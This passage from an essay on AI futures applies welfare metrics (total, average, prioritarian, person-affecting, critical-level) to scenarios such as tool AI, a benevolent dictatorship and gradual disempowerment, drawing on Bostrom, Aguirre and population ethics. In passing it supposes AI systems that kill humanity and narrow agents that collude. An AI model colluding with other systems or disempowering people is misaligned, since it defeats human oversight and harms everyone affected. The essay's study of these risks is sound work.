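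Barnett also argues that the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* applies better to an asteroid than to AI. An asteroid could leave the Earth lifeless, but AI systems that killed everyone would probably survive, build their own civilisation and spread through space. The loss would be eight billion lives, which is terrible but comparable to the number that faster medicine might save. This argument holds only if the AI civilisation would be worth about as much as the human one it replaced. If it would be worth much less, perhaps because its members felt nothing, the 20% risk in the ten-year example would again threaten a large share of the future's value.

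He would accept some delays. Waiting one year to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points seems clearly worthwhile to him, but waiting a decade to cut it by one point doesn't. Bostrom's basic model leads to the same conclusions. At an annual death rate of 1/40, waiting a year loses about as much expected life as adding 2.5 points of extinction risk. At the real death rate, it loses less than adding one point would.

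Barnett estimates that nearly a billion people, about an eighth of humanity, would die during a decade of delay. By his figures, waiting would therefore be right in the ten-year example, where it removes a 20% risk of killing everyone. He favours speed because he thinks the real risk is very low and a delay would hardly reduce it. He points out that planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. But people survived those failures and could learn from them, which they couldn't do if the first serious failure killed everyone.

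## Does giving priority to the badly off favour speed or caution?

Bostrom's models give everyone alive today equal weight. He also argues, without modelling it, that extra weight for the badly off would favour an even earlier launch. Whether he is right depends on how much extra weight the badly off get and how to apply it when the outcome is uncertain, both of which the word "prioritarian" leaves open.

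### How much priority?

The curve that a prioritarian metric applies to each person's welfare can be gentle or steep. Economists often use a family of functions named after Anthony Atkinson, in which a single number, γ (gamma), sets the strength of priority:

score = sum of w^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or sum of ln w if γ = 1

If γ is 0, this is the total metric. As γ grows, the ranking approaches leximin, as Adler and Treich (2015) note in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*. If one person is K times as well off as another, a small gain for the worse-off person counts K^γ times as much as the same gain for the other. So a small gain for someone at welfare level 4 counts twice as much as the same gain for someone at 16 if γ is ½, four times as much if γ is 1, and sixteen times if γ is 2.

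Nebel (2021) illustrates the family with these three strengths in *Utils and Shmutils*. They correspond to the square root, the logarithm and −1/w. (The formula doubles the square root, which doesn't affect the order.) Applied to the four scenarios, they give three different orders:

| Scenario | Square root (γ = ½) | Logarithm (γ = 1) | −1/w (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen AI | 12 (4th) | 7.7 (4th) | −1.67 (3rd) |
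| Tool AI | 18 (3rd) | 12.7 (2nd) | −0.41 (1st) |
| Benevolent dictatorship | 21 (1st) | 13.8 (1st) | −0.43 (2nd) |
| Gradual disempowerment | 20 (2nd) | 10.0 (3rd) | −2.16 (4th) |

If γ is below about 0.41, the order is the same as for total welfare, with disempowerment first. Above that, the dictatorship leads until tool AI overtakes it at about 1.83. Disempowerment falls behind tool AI at about 0.65 and behind the frozen future at about 1.45. Above about 1.83, the order is the same as under leximin.

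So only some prioritarians prefer tool AI. With these numbers, tool AI comes first only if a small gain for someone at 4 counts about 13 times as much as the same gain for someone at 16. Anyone who finds that excessive should rank the dictatorship higher, at least if they are certain that the ruler is benevolent.

The order also depends on where zero is. In the Atkinson family, the weight on a small gain grows without limit as a person's welfare approaches zero. Like the square root, the functions in this family can't score lives below zero, such as those in a future where a cruel ruler keeps people at −100. If γ is 1 or more, they can't score a life at zero either.

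Moving zero down until every life is above it is an obvious fix, but it can weaken the priority given to the worst-off. In the running example, moving it down by 101 units would put disempowerment first with all three functions. The worst-off and best-off groups under disempowerment would then have 102 and 201 units instead of 1 and 100, and priority has little effect when the best-off are only about twice as well off as the worst-off.

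Nebel describes another problem with this fix. Suppose two people are equally badly off, and we can either give each of them 1 unit or give one of them 3. If we set zero at their current level and use the square root, helping both scores higher, by 2 to about 1.7. Now add an option that would make both of them 100 units worse off. Nobody would choose it, but if we lower zero by 100 units to include it, helping only one person scores higher, by 20.15 to 20.10. Nebel concludes that prioritarians should reject the whole Atkinson family. Adler and Treich had favoured that family in their earlier paper and suggested setting zero at or below the worst life under consideration.

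### Less to lose and less time to wait

Bostrom gives two reasons why giving priority to the badly off would shorten the best timeline. People who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose if a launch kills everyone and more to gain if it succeeds. People who are old or sick may also die before a later, safer launch. Bostrom points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, although their younger populations narrow the gap.

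He separates this argument from the idea that an extra year does more good in a short life than in a long one. A hundred dollars usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one. A prioritarian would give the money to the poor person even if both would benefit equally.

The argument also needs a view about how age affects how well off someone is. Bostrom considers four:

| What makes someone better off | Effect of priority on the best launch date |
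|---|---|
| Having more years left | Earlier |
| Having already lived more years | Pulls later |
| Having a longer life in total | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Reaching about 70, with little gain after that | Later |

Old people are badly off if we count the years they have left, so their interest in an early launch gets extra weight. If we instead count the years already lived, the young are badly off. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because they have lived fewer years.

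Counting the whole life avoids this result, since both would die at 30 without treatment. Bostrom thinks that in rich countries, people around 80 may have the shortest expected total lifespans, because centenarians have already lived longer and children will benefit from decades of medical progress. The young therefore get less weight, which favours an earlier launch. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the pattern harder to predict.

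The last view in the table treats a life as complete after about 70 years, so that further years add nothing to its value. This would lengthen the best timeline considerably, because longer lives are a large part of the benefit of a successful launch, and that part would mostly disappear. Young people would also have the most to lose from a failure, and their interests would get more weight.

Bostrom rejects the "full cup" view, arguing that years after 70 seem less valuable mainly because so many people spend them in poor health, and that superintelligence could change that. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

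The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but much weaker evidence about whose claim is stronger, because an 85-year-old can want very much to live and still think that a 20-year-old should come first. Putting the 20-year-old first is close to the "fair innings" view in bioethics, which gives priority to people who would otherwise miss out on a normal lifespan. Bostrom mentions this view in a footnote but doesn't argue against it.

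### One gamble, several answers

Bostrom doesn't specify how priority applies to a gamble, and the choice of rule can reverse his conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three rules, including the ex ante and ex post rules. The ex ante rule applies the priority weighting to each person's expected welfare and adds up the results. The ex post rule applies the weighting to each person's welfare in each possible outcome, adds up the results, and then averages the totals according to each outcome's probability.

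The third rule uses the "equally distributed equivalent" of each outcome, which is the level of welfare that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. With the square root, if one person has 4 and another has 36, the equivalent is 16, because √4 + √36 = √16 + √16. The rule then averages these levels over outcomes.

Suppose the rest of one person's life is worth 4 and the rest of another's is worth 36. A launch has an 18% chance of raising both to 100 and otherwise leaves both with 0. With the square root as the curve, the results are:

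| Rule | Score without launch | Score with launch | Better choice | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 40 | 36 | Decline | 20% |
| Ex ante | 8 | 8.49 | Launch | 16% |
| Ex post | 8 | 3.6 | Decline | 40% |
| Equally distributed equivalent | 16 | 18 | Launch | 16% |

The ex ante rule supports Bostrom. Under it, priority lowers the chance of success needed from 20% to 16%, because the curve gives extra weight to the person at 4, whose gain from the gamble then counts for more than the loss to the person at 36. Under the ex post rule, priority instead doubles the chance needed, to 40%.

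This is because ex post priority has two effects. If both people started at 20, with the same total but no inequality, the rule would require a success rate of about 45%. Inequality lowers this to 40%, which is the effect Bostrom describes. But the rule also gives extra weight to the outcome in which both people end up with nothing, and that effect is much larger.

Stronger priority pushes the rules further apart. To compare all three strengths, suppose a failed launch leaves each person with 1 instead of 0. (With 0, the logarithm and −1/w would make the ex post rule reject any launch that carried any risk at all.) The highest acceptable risk of failure is then:

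| Strength of priority | Ex ante or equally distributed equivalent | Ex post |
|---|---|---|
| None (expected total) | 81% | 81% |
| Square root | 85% | 67% |
| Logarithm | 89% | 46% |
| −1/w | 94% | 13% |

The same pattern appears when the choice is between launching now and launching later, which is Bostrom's main concern. Suppose again that failure leaves people with 0, and that waiting would cut the risk to 5% but the person with 4 left would die before the launch. By expected total, launching now is better if the present risk is below 50.5%. With the square root, the limit is 65.5% under the ex ante rule and 42.5% under the ex post rule. So ex post priority favours more caution even when the worse-off person can't wait.

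Even the ex ante result depends on whether we count whole lives or only what remains of them. The example gives priority to people whose remaining lives are worth little. Suppose the person with 4 left is old and has already had 32, while the other is a newborn. Without a launch, both lives are worth 36 in total. If we count whole lives, the ex ante score is 12 without the launch and about 11.3 with it, so declining is better. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest for people who have been poor or ill all their lives, and weaker for people who have had good lives and are now old.

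### What each rule gives up

Each rule violates a principle that seems hard to deny. The ex post rule violates ex ante Pareto, which requires us to prefer a gamble that gives everyone better prospects. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 20, and a gamble would give each of them a 40% chance of 100 and otherwise 0. The gamble doubles each person's expected welfare to 40 but lowers the ex post score from about 8.9 to 8. The rule would therefore reject a gamble that is in everyone's interest, and Adler and Treich call it "paternalistic" in this sense.

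The ex ante rule respects everyone's prospects but violates state dominance, which requires us to prefer an option whose outcome is better whatever happens. Imagine an AI transition in which a coin toss decides which of two people gets a welfare level of 64 and which gets 4. Each person's expected welfare is 34, so the ex ante rule prefers the coin toss to giving both 33 for certain. But however the coin lands, the square-root score is 10, compared with about 11.5 for the equal split. Someone following the rule would choose the coin toss and then want to undo it once the coin landed. Adler and Treich regard this inconsistency over time as a strong argument for the ex post rule.

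This matters for AI because nobody knows exactly who would end up rich. If everyone had the same small chance of joining a tiny class of owners, the ex ante rule would treat the future as equal, even if it were certain that nearly everyone would end up with very little.

The equally distributed equivalent satisfies state dominance, and it respects everyone's prospects when they all share the same fate. But it violates separability, because people whom the decision doesn't affect can change the result. If we add a third person to the original launch example, someone already dead whose life was worth 1, the scores become 9 without the launch and about 8.9 with it, so declining is now better. The more such people we count, the closer the chance of success needed to justify launching gets to the ex post rule's 40%, so the case for launching superintelligence would, oddly, depend on whether we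 counted our ancestors.

The score under the same rule also depends on whether people's fates are linked. If each person had an independent 18% chance of 100, the launch would score about 10.6 instead of 18, because one might live while the other died. The rule therefore permits a risk of everyone dying together that it would reject if each person faced the same risk independently. Some people have the opposite intuition, that simultaneous deaths are worse, and Adler and Treich show how to adjust the ex post rule to reflect that.

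The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a two-person case to show that no prioritarian rule can satisfy both ex ante Pareto and state dominance. Ranking by expected total welfare satisfies both, as well as separability, which gives utilitarians one of their best arguments against prioritarianism. Some prioritarians try to avoid the problem by judging an act only by its actual outcome. But someone deciding about a launch doesn't know the outcome in advance and would still need a way to choose.

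A more promising reply is that expected welfare is the wrong measure of a person's prospects. A chance of gaining 20 units may not make up for an equal chance of losing 20. If the right curve for a person's own risks happens to match the curve for priority, the ex post rule satisfies all the principles, and the two people at 20 would themselves turn down the 40% gamble.

But the curves may not match. If these two people have the risk aversion that Bostrom takes from health economics, each would accept a chance of success above about 30%, while the ex post rule with the square root would require about 45%. If the chance were between those figures, the rule would still reject a risk that both of them want to take.

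### The same choices in climate economics

Economists have found that these choices affect climate policy. Cutting emissions costs people today and benefits later generations, who will probably be richer. In a simple model by Adler and Treich with two equal periods and known outcomes, giving priority to the badly off therefore reduces how much people today should give up for later generations. As that priority gets stronger, the best plan approaches equal consumption in both periods.

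Adler and Treich also report a model in which a planner decides how much to save for a later period without knowing what other resources people will have then. Under fairly general conditions, a planner following the ex ante rule saves less than one maximising the expected total, because people in the later period have higher expected welfare. A planner following the ex post rule gives more weight to the possibility that the later period turns out badly, and so saves more than under the ex ante rule and, if priority is strong enough, more than under the expected total. As in the launch example, the rule for risk determines whether priority leads to more or less precaution.

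The effect of giving priority to the badly off also depends on who pays. Adler, Anthoff and colleagues studied this in *Priority for the Worse Off and the Social Cost of Carbon*, using a climate model that divides the world into regions. The social cost of carbon is the loss of present consumption that would be as bad as the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. If Africa, the model's poorest region, pays for cutting emissions, stronger priority lowers the social cost of carbon. If the United States pays, stronger priority can raise or lower it. The model doesn't include uncertainty, so it doesn't test the rules for risk.

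Bostrom's argument likewise assumes that the badly off would bear most of the harm from waiting, by dying before a launch. Rich countries could take on part of this burden by paying for existing treatments in poor ones. Fewer of the people he worries about would then die while waiting, and in his own models the best delay is longer when death rates are lower.

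## Could tool AI be the best future, and by which metric?

Anyone who wants to delay superintelligence therefore has a reason to look for better medicine elsewhere. Supporters of tool AI think controllable systems could provide that medicine and most of the other things people want from superintelligence, at far less risk. In the running example, tool AI ranks first on the worst-off metric but not on the average or the median. To rank first on those, it would have to deliver more than the example assumes, or the alternatives would have to be riskier.

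### What the tools would do

LessWrong's *Tool AI* attributes the term to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His example was Google Maps, which plans a route and shows it to the user, who does the driving. He agreed that AI agents were dangerous but thought nobody needed to build them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, replied that tools would be hard to specify and make safe for similar reasons.

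The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* (August 2025) describes a world that chooses tool AI. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed researchers and wrote a scenario that runs to 2035, which they neither predict nor endorse. People in this world use AI to speed up progress but make the important judgments themselves, and they avoid making AI too general or too agentic (able to pursue goals on its own).

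Poverty remains a problem in the scenario. One remedy is "capital dividend funds", which would own shares in AI infrastructure, robots and automated factories and pay dividends to citizens. Erkers also discussed the trade-off between safety and speed in Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2025).

Nearly every expert interviewed preferred a tool AI future, "at least for the near term". A commenter on the Foresight Institute's launch post reported that only one of 39 people in their own survey had voted to ban AI agents. Someone from the project replied that the experts mostly saw tool AI as an interim solution that would keep open the option of building more general AI later, and might have reacted differently to being locked into tool AI forever.

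### Aguirre's case for control

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute and contributed to the scenario, makes a fuller argument in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He classifies AI systems by their intelligence, generality and autonomy. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, is very capable but narrow. Systems that combine two of these properties are more useful and need much more care. Aguirre would prohibit systems that have all three to a high degree.

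His reason is that autonomy and control conflict. In Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), a podcast interview, he explains that autonomy is the ability to keep acting without human input, while control requires that input. A system that must keep asking for approval works at human speed, and nobody can properly oversee one that works 50 times faster.

Aguirre distinguishes control from safety. Parents try hard to keep their children safe, but their children don't control them. A superintelligence might likewise be good for people, though Aguirre doubts anyone could control it. On a welfare metric, control has value only if it improves lives, so his argument has to rest mainly on the danger of getting an uncontrollable system wrong.

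Aguirre accepts that narrow tools won't be enough for every task. It would probably be hard to build an AI that writes good poetry but not essays. However, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, didn't need to be general to solve a problem that scientists had failed to solve for decades. He would start with a problem and build only as much intelligence, generality and autonomy as it requires.

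He also admits that cures for diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost". He expects large job losses over a period of years even without AGI.

### How risky the alternatives must be

With the example's numbers, tool AI can come first on more metrics if trying for one of the other advanced futures might kill everyone. Suppose extinction scores 0 and tool AI carries no such risk. Tool AI then has the higher expected score if the risk on the other path is above these levels:

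| Metric | Against the dictatorship | Against disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 31% | 51% |
| Median | 36% | already ahead |
| Square root, ex post | 14% | 10% |
| Worst-off | already ahead | already ahead |

Someone who ranks futures by average welfare would therefore put tool AI first only if they were very pessimistic about the alternatives or expected much more from tool AI. With no extinction risk, tool AI's average would have to more than double to beat disempowerment's. On the square-root score, an extinction risk of one in seven is enough to put tool AI first.

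The thresholds rise if tool AI is dangerous too. Aguirre worries, for example, that capable tools could do the work of a team of chemists for someone who wants chemical weapons. He would restrict the public release of powerful models because users can strip out their safeguards.

### Getting the gains to the bottom

Tool AI's lead on the worst-off metric depends on the assumption that its two lowest groups reach 9. If the same 66 units of welfare were spread as 1, 4, 9, 16 and 36, the average would still be 13.2, but the dictatorship would come first on the worst-off metric, with a score of 4. Moving 5 units from the top group to the bottom two would give 5, 5, 9, 16 and 31, and put tool AI back in first place.

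That is a small transfer, but it may have to cross borders, because the groups are fifths of humanity. Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* warns that countries with leading AI companies may capture a disproportionate share of the gains, while those that depend on cheap labour or on money sent home by workers abroad struggle to adapt. Aguirre suggests that governments could tax AI companies and put some of the money into a fund that pays dividends to the public. Countries with no such companies have little to tax, so national dividend funds could make the median American or Chinese citizen much better off and do nothing for the poorest fifth of the world.

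Epoch AI's *Controlling the Capital After AGI* describes other ways to share the gains within a country: free public services that cover food and housing, and grants of capital that owners may face limits on selling. Free services protect badly off people who would lose their money, while capital gives them an income of their own.

Wages might help for a while. The commenter on the launch post expected automating office work to raise demand for physical work, which would lift most people out of poverty until robots took those jobs too. Aguirre is less confident. Automation makes some goods cheaper and others more expensive, and he finds it "deeply unclear" whether people on the losing side of rising inequality end up better off.

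### Longer lives without superintelligence

On the person-affecting metric, tool AI's main disadvantage is that people might die before superintelligence could have saved them. Bostrom gets his 97% threshold by comparing 1,400 more years of life with the 40 people can expect without superintelligence. If tool AI raised those 40 years to L, launching superintelligence would be worth a risk below 1 − L/1,400.

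That formula applies when the choice is to launch now or never. If people can wait while research makes a launch safer, the same increase in L also strengthens the case for waiting. The last two columns of the table below apply Bostrom's basic timing model to longer lives, assuming no discounting, a starting risk of 50%, and research that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| Remaining years with tools (L) | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Risk at the best launch date | Best delay |
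|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97% | 19% | 9 years |
| 80 | 94% | 10% | 15 years |
| 200 | 86% | 4% | 24 years |
| 700 | 50% | 0.7% | 41 years |
| 1,260 | 10% | 0.07% | 62 years |

Raising L from 40 to 200 lowers the now-or-never threshold by only 11 percentage points, but it cuts the risk worth accepting at the best launch date to about a fifth. So as a permanent replacement for superintelligence, tool AI would have to extend human lifespans nearly as much as superintelligence would, but much smaller medical gains make a difference if tool AI is used while waiting for a safer launch. This fits the experts' preference for tool AI as an interim solution.

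The long delays assume that safety research keeps up its pace for decades, which is optimistic. Bostrom's more detailed model includes diminishing returns to safety research, but he still finds that a medical breakthrough before superintelligence lengthens the best pause. The treatment wouldn't need to be available yet. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they would expect a 50-year wait to involve about as many deaths as nine and a half years at today's death rate, because five years would pass at the full rate and 45 at a tenth of it.

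Discounting limits this effect. Each year of delay reduces the present value of a launch by roughly the death rate plus the discount rate. Today's death rate in the model is 2.5%, so with 3% discounting the yearly loss is 5.5%. If medicine cut the death rate to 0.07%, the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch, the loss would still be about 3.1%. With 1.5% discounting, it would fall from 4% to about 1.6%, and without discounting, from 2.5% to 0.07%. So Bostrom finds only moderately longer pauses at 3%, and much longer ones at 1.5% if the AI risk is still high. Even if people stopped dying, he thinks it could be best to launch eventually if life afterwards would be much better, people discount the future and safety keeps improving.

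He doubts that such a breakthrough will come just before AGI. New treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people, while AI at that stage could raise death rates by spreading biological weapons or helping cause a war. He considers a breakthrough more plausible if AGI is several decades away. A tool AI future might provide those decades, but only if people deliberately held AGI back.

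Aguirre says that if people wait until AGI is safe, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards." For people alive today, that depends on how long the wait is. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 1.2 billion people, or 15% of humanity, would die in 20 years unless AI tools saved some of them.

### What limited AI has done for medicine

Some limited medical tools clearly work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without AI, and the AI group had no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown a 44% cut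 in radiologists' reading workload, according to the news service ecancer (January 2026).

This is close to what supporters of tool AI have in mind, since a narrow system improved the work of doctors who stayed in charge. The saved labour could matter most where radiologists are scarce, if poorer health systems can afford the tool. But these results measure cancer detection rather than how much longer women live, and one better screening test won't raise anyone's remaining life expectancy to 200 years.

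Other tools have done badly outside the laboratory. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a system the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and a doctor who has done so has little use for the warning. This failure is a reason to run trials like the Swedish one before relying on a tool, and such trials take years.

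So the evidence supports modest gains. On the person-affecting metric, these gains make a short wait somewhat easier to justify but hardly affect the case against waiting forever. A tool that slowed ageing would have a much larger effect, but neither example is evidence that such a tool is coming.

### Keeping tools from becoming agents

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that tools tend to turn into agents because complex real-world tasks require a system to make its own decisions under uncertainty. A tool sends an email when told to, whereas an agent can take on a goal such as making customers happier and work out the steps itself. It also described the AI of August 2025 as mostly tools that responded to one prompt at a time.

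Developers were already aiming beyond tool AI. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, saw the field's next goal as agents that can pursue complex, open-ended aims requiring judgment and creativity. Such agents can act independently on people's behalf, whereas a tool leaves a human largely in control.

Aguirre would still allow a personal assistant that is general but neither very intelligent nor very autonomous. Keeping it that way would be difficult because, as he concedes, market forces mostly push towards systems with all three properties, although computing costs give companies some reason to use smaller and narrower models.

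Researchers have looked for designs that would make restraint less of a sacrifice. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers it theoretically possible to separate great intelligence from agency, for example in an "oracle" that answers questions and has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests limiting agents to a narrow field and a few possible actions, and having a trustworthy non-agentic AI check whether a proposed action could cause harm. It warns that even narrow systems might collude.

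*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) responds to the worry that more active rivals would outcompete tool AI. In its design, the AI only makes predictions, and separate software runs searches and other tools for it under rules that people can audit. The predictor can then use fresh information without learning to steer the world. This is a good answer for science and forecasting, where people mainly want to know things, but a weaker one for personal agents, whose users want things done. The paper leaves full agents for later work.

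Restraint would therefore need enforcement. In an example from *Keep The Future Human*, the US government tells every company that is based in the US, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop any training run above 10²⁷ calculations. It also limits running AI to 10²⁰ calculations per second. The government urges other countries to do the same, warns that it may lift its own pause if they refuse, and sets up a licensing system within about a year. These limits restrict computing power, which affects how capable a system is but not how much freedom its owner gives it. Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a podcast episode from May 2026, adds legal liability, limits on access and external guardrails.

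Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could leap ahead when the pause ends, and people would have had less practice with weaker systems. He also warns that strict enforcement could require a powerful apparatus of control and push the world toward totalitarianism. That would undermine the case for tool AI on the worst-off metric, which rests largely on avoiding rulers whom nobody can remove.

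## What changes when future people and digital minds count?

The running example has so far included only people alive today. If civilisation survives, most of the people in any of these futures haven't been born yet, and some beings may not be human. Counting them can move a future from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

Suppose we add later lives to the original five groups in each scenario. The frozen future adds 100 groups at welfare 4, tool AI adds 100 at 16, and the dictatorship adds 100 at 25. Gradual disempowerment, again without transfers, adds 10,000 groups at 1, all of them digital minds, meaning AI systems or emulated people that may have welfare of their own. Each group still has about 1.6 billion members, so the first three futures gain about 160 billion people each and the last gains about 16 trillion digital minds.

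| Scenario | Total | Average | Median | Worst-off | Square root | Person-affecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen AI | 434 | 4.1 | 4 | 1 | 212 | 34 |
| Tool AI | 1,666 | 15.9 | 16 | 9 | 418 | 66 |
| Benevolent dictatorship | 2,595 | 24.7 | 25 | 4 | 521 | 95 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 10,136 | 1.01 | 1 | 1 | 10,020 | 136 |

When future people and digital minds count, disempowerment stays first on the total but falls from first to last on the average, both because of the digital minds. It also falls from third to last on the median and rises from second to first on the square-root score. The worst-off ranking stays the same because none of the added lives is worse than the worst life already counted.

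The person-affecting ranking doesn't change either, because that metric excludes everyone who was added. It would still put disempowerment first if all 16 trillion digital minds had a welfare of −100. Many people who are neutral about creating happy lives would object to that, and some of them accept the Asymmetry, the view that adding a miserable life makes an outcome worse but adding a happy one doesn't make it better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty with this view. Some future children will have bad lives, and if good lives can't make up for them, it would be better if everyone stopped having children.

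### Which minds count?

If the digital minds have no welfare, they aren't counted, and disempowerment has only its original five groups. Its total of 136 is then the lowest of the four, but its average of 27.2 is the highest. Having no welfare is different from having a welfare of zero. If the minds were counted as lives with zero welfare, the average would be about 0.01 and disempowerment would still come last.

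Someone unsure whether these minds have welfare could rank the futures by expected score. Disempowerment then comes first on total welfare if the probability that they have welfare is above about 25%, and first on average welfare if it is below about 9.5%. Evidence that AI systems are conscious would therefore improve disempowerment's position on the total and worsen it on the average.

The total also depends on whether the digital lives are good. If each counted as −1 instead of 1, disempowerment's total would fall to −9,864. Asking the digital minds may not settle whether their lives are good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, points out that people could design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy a kind of servitude that might still be bad. Many groups of people won better treatment by protesting and striking,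 but chickens can't do this, and companies might build digital minds that wouldn't want to.

The number of minds also depends on whether identical copies count separately. If 10,000 groups of identical copies counted as one group, disempowerment's total would be 137 and its average 22.8, which would put it last on the total and second on the average. Someone who wants 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, a preference Moorhouse and MacAskill consider possible, would count each copy separately.

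### The repugnant conclusion

Disempowerment wins on total welfare only because it has so many digital minds. Its total is higher than the dictatorship's once it has more than 2,459 groups of digital minds with a welfare of 1, even though nearly everyone under the dictatorship has a welfare of 25. If each mind had a welfare of only 0.01, about 246,000 groups would be enough.

Parfit called the general version of this the repugnant conclusion. For any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger imaginable population would be better, even though its members' lives would be barely worth living. The total metric implies this because enough small positive numbers add up to more than any fixed sum. Digital minds make such populations less far-fetched because software is easy to copy.

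Giving priority to the badly off can make the problem worse. Suppose disempowerment had 1,000 groups of digital minds instead of 10,000. Its total would be 1,136, less than half the dictatorship's, but its square-root score would be 1,020, compared with 521 for the dictatorship. A larger population can therefore rank higher even with less total welfare, which the same encyclopedia entry calls the "super-repugnant" conclusion. This happens because most of the larger population's welfare goes to lives at a low level, where the square-root curve gives each unit more weight.

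Other prioritarian curves give very different results. With a logarithmic curve, the digital minds at welfare 1 add nothing, because the logarithm of 1 is zero, and disempowerment comes last. With −1/w, every life lowers the score, even one at welfare 25. Adding a constant to everyone's score doesn't affect the ranking if all the futures contain the same number of people, but if the numbers differ, it changes how much an extra life is worth.

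A critical-level metric sets that value explicitly as a level c, above which a life counts as worth adding, and counts only how far each life is above or below c. On the total version, a very small change in c can move disempowerment from first to last, since it ranks first if c is below about 0.76 and last if c is above about 0.98.

A critical level above zero avoids the repugnant conclusion but leads to what philosophers call the very sadistic conclusion. If c is 2, disempowerment scores −9,874, even though every life in it is worth living. A world that contains only today's five groups, all tormented at −100, scores −510, so it ranks higher.

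The repugnant conclusion may be acceptable. A life at 1 is by definition good for the person living it, and the worst-off fifth in the frozen future live at that level. Few people think it would have been better if that fifth had never been born. Philosophers have also proved that every rule that avoids the conclusion violates some other principle that looks hard to deny. It is still hard to believe that 16 trillion minds who barely benefit from existing are worth more than 160 billion flourishing people.

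### Averages and remote lives

The average metric avoids the repugnant conclusion, since adding lives with a welfare of 1 can never raise a population's average to 25. But it also implies that creating the digital minds was a terrible mistake, because they lower the average in the disempowerment future from 27.2 to 1.01. It implies this even though each has a life worth living and, in the example, their existence harms nobody.

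Grill's *Sum of Averages* (2023) lists this preference for small populations among the common objections to the average. Another objection is known as Egyptology. Suppose a couple could have a child whose welfare would be 10. The child raises the average if everyone else who ever lives averages 5, and lowers it if they average 15. So whether the birth is good depends partly on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which seems irrelevant.

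One possible fix is to average only over people born at about the same time. Grill proposes averaging within each period and adding up the averages. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) objects that distant contemporaries are no more relevant than the ancient dead. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child had no reason to think about Egyptians across the Atlantic, just as we have no reason to think about aliens in another galaxy.

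They also show that Grill's rule can favour a change that makes everyone worse off. Suppose three people have welfare 11, 21 and 31. The first is born in the second period and the other two in the first, so the period averages are 11 and 26, which sum to a score of 37. If each person loses 1 unit and the middle person is born in the second period instead, the averages become 15 and 30, and the score rises to 45. This seems decisive against the rule, because a rule for ranking welfare shouldn't favour a change that harms everyone.

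When judging whether a new life makes a future better, it is reasonable to give some weight to how others fare. Tarsney and colleagues accept that how well off a child would be compared with the people around them might matter, because those people share a community or trade with one another. Digital minds who work for human owners would have that kind of relationship with their owners. Ranking futures by average welfare goes much further, since it makes every life relevant to every other.

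Ranking by average welfare may not even keep large numbers from dominating. Suppose there are 20,000 groups of other lives, long ago or far away, whose welfare is 0.5 whatever we do. The average is then about 0.63 under the dictatorship and 0.67 under disempowerment, so the order reverses. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove more generally that with a large enough unaffected background population, the average ranks our options as a critical-level metric does, with the critical level set at the background population's average welfare. Here, a large enough background favours disempowerment if its average is below about 0.76. Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations may be large enough for this to matter. Nobody knows what the background average is if animals or aliens count.

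### The tyranny of the worst-off and the tyranny of numbers

Large populations don't dominate the worst-off metric, but it has the opposite fault. It can rule out a small sacrifice no matter how many people would benefit. Suppose every generation has a welfare of 10, and the present one could give up 1 unit so that each later generation gains 0.01. If we add up welfare, the sacrifice is worth making when there are more than 100 later generations. If we add up the square roots of welfare, there must be at least 103. Leximin rules it out even if there are a billion, because the present generation would become the worst-off.

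Asheim and Zuber (2018), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, use Fleurbaey and Tungodden's terms for these two faults. Under the tyranny of aggregation, tiny gains for enough well-off people can justify a much larger loss for someone badly off. Under the tyranny of non-aggregation, a small gain for the worst-off person can justify losses for any number of others.

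They prove that any rule in a wide class must have one fault or the other if it satisfies replication invariance. This principle requires that if two distributions are equally good, they remain equally good when we add the same number of copies of everyone to both. It is more demanding than it sounds because it stops a rule from treating a large population differently from a small one with the same proportions.

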